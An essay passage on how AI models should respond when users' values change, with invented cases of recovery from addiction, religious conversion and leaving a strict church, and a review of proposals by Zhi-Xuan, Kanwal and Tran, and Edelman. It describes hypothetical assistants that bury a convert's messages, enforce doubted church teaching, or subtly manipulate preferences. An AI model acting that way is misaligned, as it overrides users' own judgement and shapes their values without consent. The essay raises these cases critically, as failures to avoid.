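An assistant could hinder changes in a person's values without forbidding anything. In one of Ammann's examples, George uses an AI assistant to find a new hobby or community. If it searches only for things that fit the values he already has, he is less likely to discover something he would come to value. As his options narrow, he also has less chance to notice that the assistant's picture of him is incomplete.

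Old data can harm someone recovering from an addiction. Suppose an assistant has ten years of records in which John drank every day, followed by 30 days in which he didn't. If it gave each day equal weight, it would still describe him as drinking on 99% of days and keep suggesting bars. But deleting the record would hurt him too, since he may want the assistant to keep vodka advertisements away from him. The assistant should remember that he drank without treating this as evidence of what he wants now.

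A religious convert might set off several false alarms. Grace, another invented person, has been an atheist for forty years and starts going to church after her mother dies. Within two months she has dropped her Sunday football, made new friends and begun giving away a tenth of her income. An assistant that compared these changes with her past behaviour might put her new friends' invitations at the bottom of her inbox and suggest a grief counsellor.

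Ammann's argument covers only legitimate changes, so it doesn't protect every conversion, since the cult in her example also gave its members new values. But the assistant could check whether Grace can still slow down or leave. It could ask whether she feels free to miss a Sunday and whether she still sees people who disagree with her. If the answers are reassuring, it should help her get to church on time.

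Leaving a strict upbringing can look even more like an addiction. Suppose that at 24 Owen begins to doubt his church's teaching. He asks his assistant to unblock the dating app, feels guilty the next morning and asks it to block the app again. A month later he does the same thing. Like Dana with her betting, he sets limits, removes them late at night and regrets it. His record also contains years of calm statements that he didn't want this. An assistant that treated each visit to the app as a relapse would be helping to enforce the teaching he has begun to doubt.

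The difference between him and Dana may be that his beliefs are changing. If he is reading about other churches and talking to gay Christians, his midnight requests may be early signs of what he will eventually think in the mornings too. The assistant could keep those sources easy to find and stop offering him long contracts. It wouldn't have to push him to leave, because some people examine such doubts and stay.

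### Can the assistant be neutral?

If the assistant does nothing, it favours whichever desire is already stronger, and the betting company has spent money on strengthening Dana's desire to bet. So a designer can't avoid these judgements by having the assistant do nothing.

Simply carrying out her requests isn't neutral either. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become highly effective at satisfying wants it helped to create. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems that structure how people interact are "never neutral", because any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

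Asking Dana what she endorses doesn't avoid the problem, because every way of asking favours some version of her. That version might be Dana at midnight or at breakfast, Dana before or after a change, or a better-informed Dana whom the designer has to imagine.

The assistant can be neutral in a more modest sense by treating wants the same way, whatever they are for. A late-night request to buy cello strings, donate to a church or place a bet would then go through the same steps. This makes it harder for a designer's dislike of gambling or religion to affect the result.

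But the same rule can burden some people more than others. A 24-hour delay hardly affects someone who plans everything, but it greatly restricts someone who loves catching a train on impulse. Users could choose their own delays, though their mood at the time could affect the choice.

Some biases are still worse than others. If the assistant wrongly makes Dana wait until morning, she loses an evening's betting, but if it wrongly opens the app, she may lose her savings. If it hides messages from Owen, he could lose years. A designer who can't be neutral can still prefer mistakes that users will notice and can easily undo. This preference is a value too, but people who disagree about betting and religion could probably share it.

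### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, not only its user's preferences. They point out that common training methods already work somewhat like this, since the people who rate an AI's answers mostly judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they are what the raters personally want.

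In their sketch, an ideal assistant isn't certain it knows what someone wants. It admits that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade someone from causing harm in anger and refuse to take part.

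Under this approach, the assistant would remind Alice of her instruction and ask what had changed, but it would not decide for her that health matters more than pleasure. This is a sensible limit on its role, since people expect a good secretary to mention a forgotten promise, but not to hide their post to make them keep it.

The main objection is that the standard leaves open the difficult question of which ways of changing are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant should support "normatively acceptable" ways of changing, and society must decide collectively what a good assistant does. In Owen's church, most members might agree that a good assistant protects young men from temptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want everyone affected to agree on the standards, which should give Owen a say. But at 20 he might vote with his church.

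### Rules for how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose that the assistant pursue its user's wellbeing only within five limits. It should avoid setting the user's urges, goals, commitments and values against one another. The outcome should be one the user endorses in hindsight, including how it came about. The assistant should limit how far and how fast it shifts the user's preferences, and it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should protect their future options.

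Some of these limits would help even when people disagree about values. The assistant could correct Dana's belief that she is due a win, or Owen's belief that gay men are always lonely, without telling either of them how to live. To protect their future options, it would favour keeping Dana's savings intact and Owen's contacts on his phone.

The limit on influence is harder to apply, because the assistant has to compare the person's preferences with a baseline, which is how they would have developed without its help. Suppose we represent Dana's preference by the share of nights on which she bets. With the assistant's help, that share falls to 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% over four months, but it would have stayed at 70% otherwise. The assistant's influence is the sum of the monthly differences from the baseline, and the limit is 0.8.

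| | Baseline of 70%, with the company's notifications | Baseline of 30%, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant helps her cut down | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Assistant does nothing | 0 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 |

If the baseline includes the notifications, the rule forbids the assistant to help her and allows it to do nothing. Leaving them out of the baseline reverses both results without changing the formula, so the choice of baseline decides the answer.

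Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem. They say that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when someone's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that their five limits are normative choices, not the only correct ones. The main objection to their proposal is therefore that it can't replace a judgement about which changes are good. But it does make that judgement visible, so a user or regulator who saw that a company had chosen the 70% baseline could ask why.

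### Recording values as well as preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) attributes part of the problem to how AI systems represent what people want. A ranking of preferences can contain values, social pressure, fads and addictions without distinguishing between them. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values.

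One version represents a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and not only as a means to something else. If a user says she wants to be healthy, the assistant might find out that she cares about vitality and enjoying movement, not about living as long as possible. When Dana plays the cello, she might pay attention to the sound and to how well she and her friend play together. If she pays attention only to the next result when she bets, betting wouldn't count as one of her values, however often she does it.

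Edelman and colleagues describe a trial of this approach, in which an AI interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some first wanted it to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion, but on reflection they focused on whether she could talk to trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

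The approach also offers a way to judge changes in a person's values. A new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should apply. For example, Owen might realise that what he admires in his church's teaching is faithfulness, and that he could be faithful to a man.

Edelman and colleagues say the distinction imposes no particular vision of a good life, and compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people speak but not what they say. The main objection is that deciding what counts as a value already favours some lives over others. Victor has smoked contentedly for thirty years, but by this standard his smoking may be only a taste or an addiction. If the assistant protected only values, it would give his smoking less weight than a neighbour's running, though both men endorse what they do.

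Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran complain that the proposal lacks mechanisms for training or controlling an AI system. An interview that helps people reflect may also change what they think. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think through their values or subtly manipulating them. If Dana said after such an interview that she cared about music and not about winning, she might have discovered this about herself or picked it up from the questions.
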